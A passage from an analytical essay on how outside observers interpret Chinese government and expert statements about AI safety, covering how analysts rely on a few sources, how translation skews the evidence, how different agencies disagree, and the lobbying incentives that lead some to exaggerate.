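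Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. China's leaders could therefore fear such an AI out of self-interest alone, which makes the fear easier to believe. Even if that fear is sincere, they may fear falling behind the United States more, and their speeches cannot show which fear is greater.

### What outsiders miss, and why some exaggerate

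Foreign analysts rely heavily on a few people who speak to foreigners about safety. Zeng Yi appears in three of the 11 entries in MIRI's memo, which also cites the Carnegie study of CnAISDA and an interview by Concordia AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report with Zeng for the CAC's forum and co-wrote the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. These people know the subject well, but their agreement is not independent confirmation.

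Translation narrows the evidence further. Speeches that mention loss of control are more likely to reach English readers than speeches on factory robots, even if the latter are far more common. A single word can also be ambiguous. The Korea Times reports that a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, called the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". The word may reflect his fear that agents will escape human control, or it may only mean that they make mistakes, which is an ordinary engineering concern.

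No single agency speaks for China, either. The minister of state security put political subversion first among AI risks, CAICT gave loss of control medium-low priority, and the foreign ministry is seeking members for WAICO. An analyst can support almost any of the four readings by choosing just one of these sources to quote. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment complained that Western readers tended to dismiss Chinese regulations as irrelevant or see them only as a move in a geopolitical contest.

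Companies that want government contracts or lighter regulation benefit when Washington sees China as reckless. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on lobbying there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Safety advocates have the opposite incentive, because limits on American AI are easier to defend if China might accept them too. Tse (2025) attacked the argument that Americans need not care about safety because China doesn't. He knows Chinese AI policy far better than most of the people he was answering, but his organisation promotes cooperation between the two countries.

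Beijing benefits from stressing the risks of AI when it recruits members for WAICO, but from downplaying them when an American company proposes that everyone slow down. In September 2026, the same month that TC260 warned about self-improving AI, China Daily published an opinion article that dismissed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "self-serving bid for profit".
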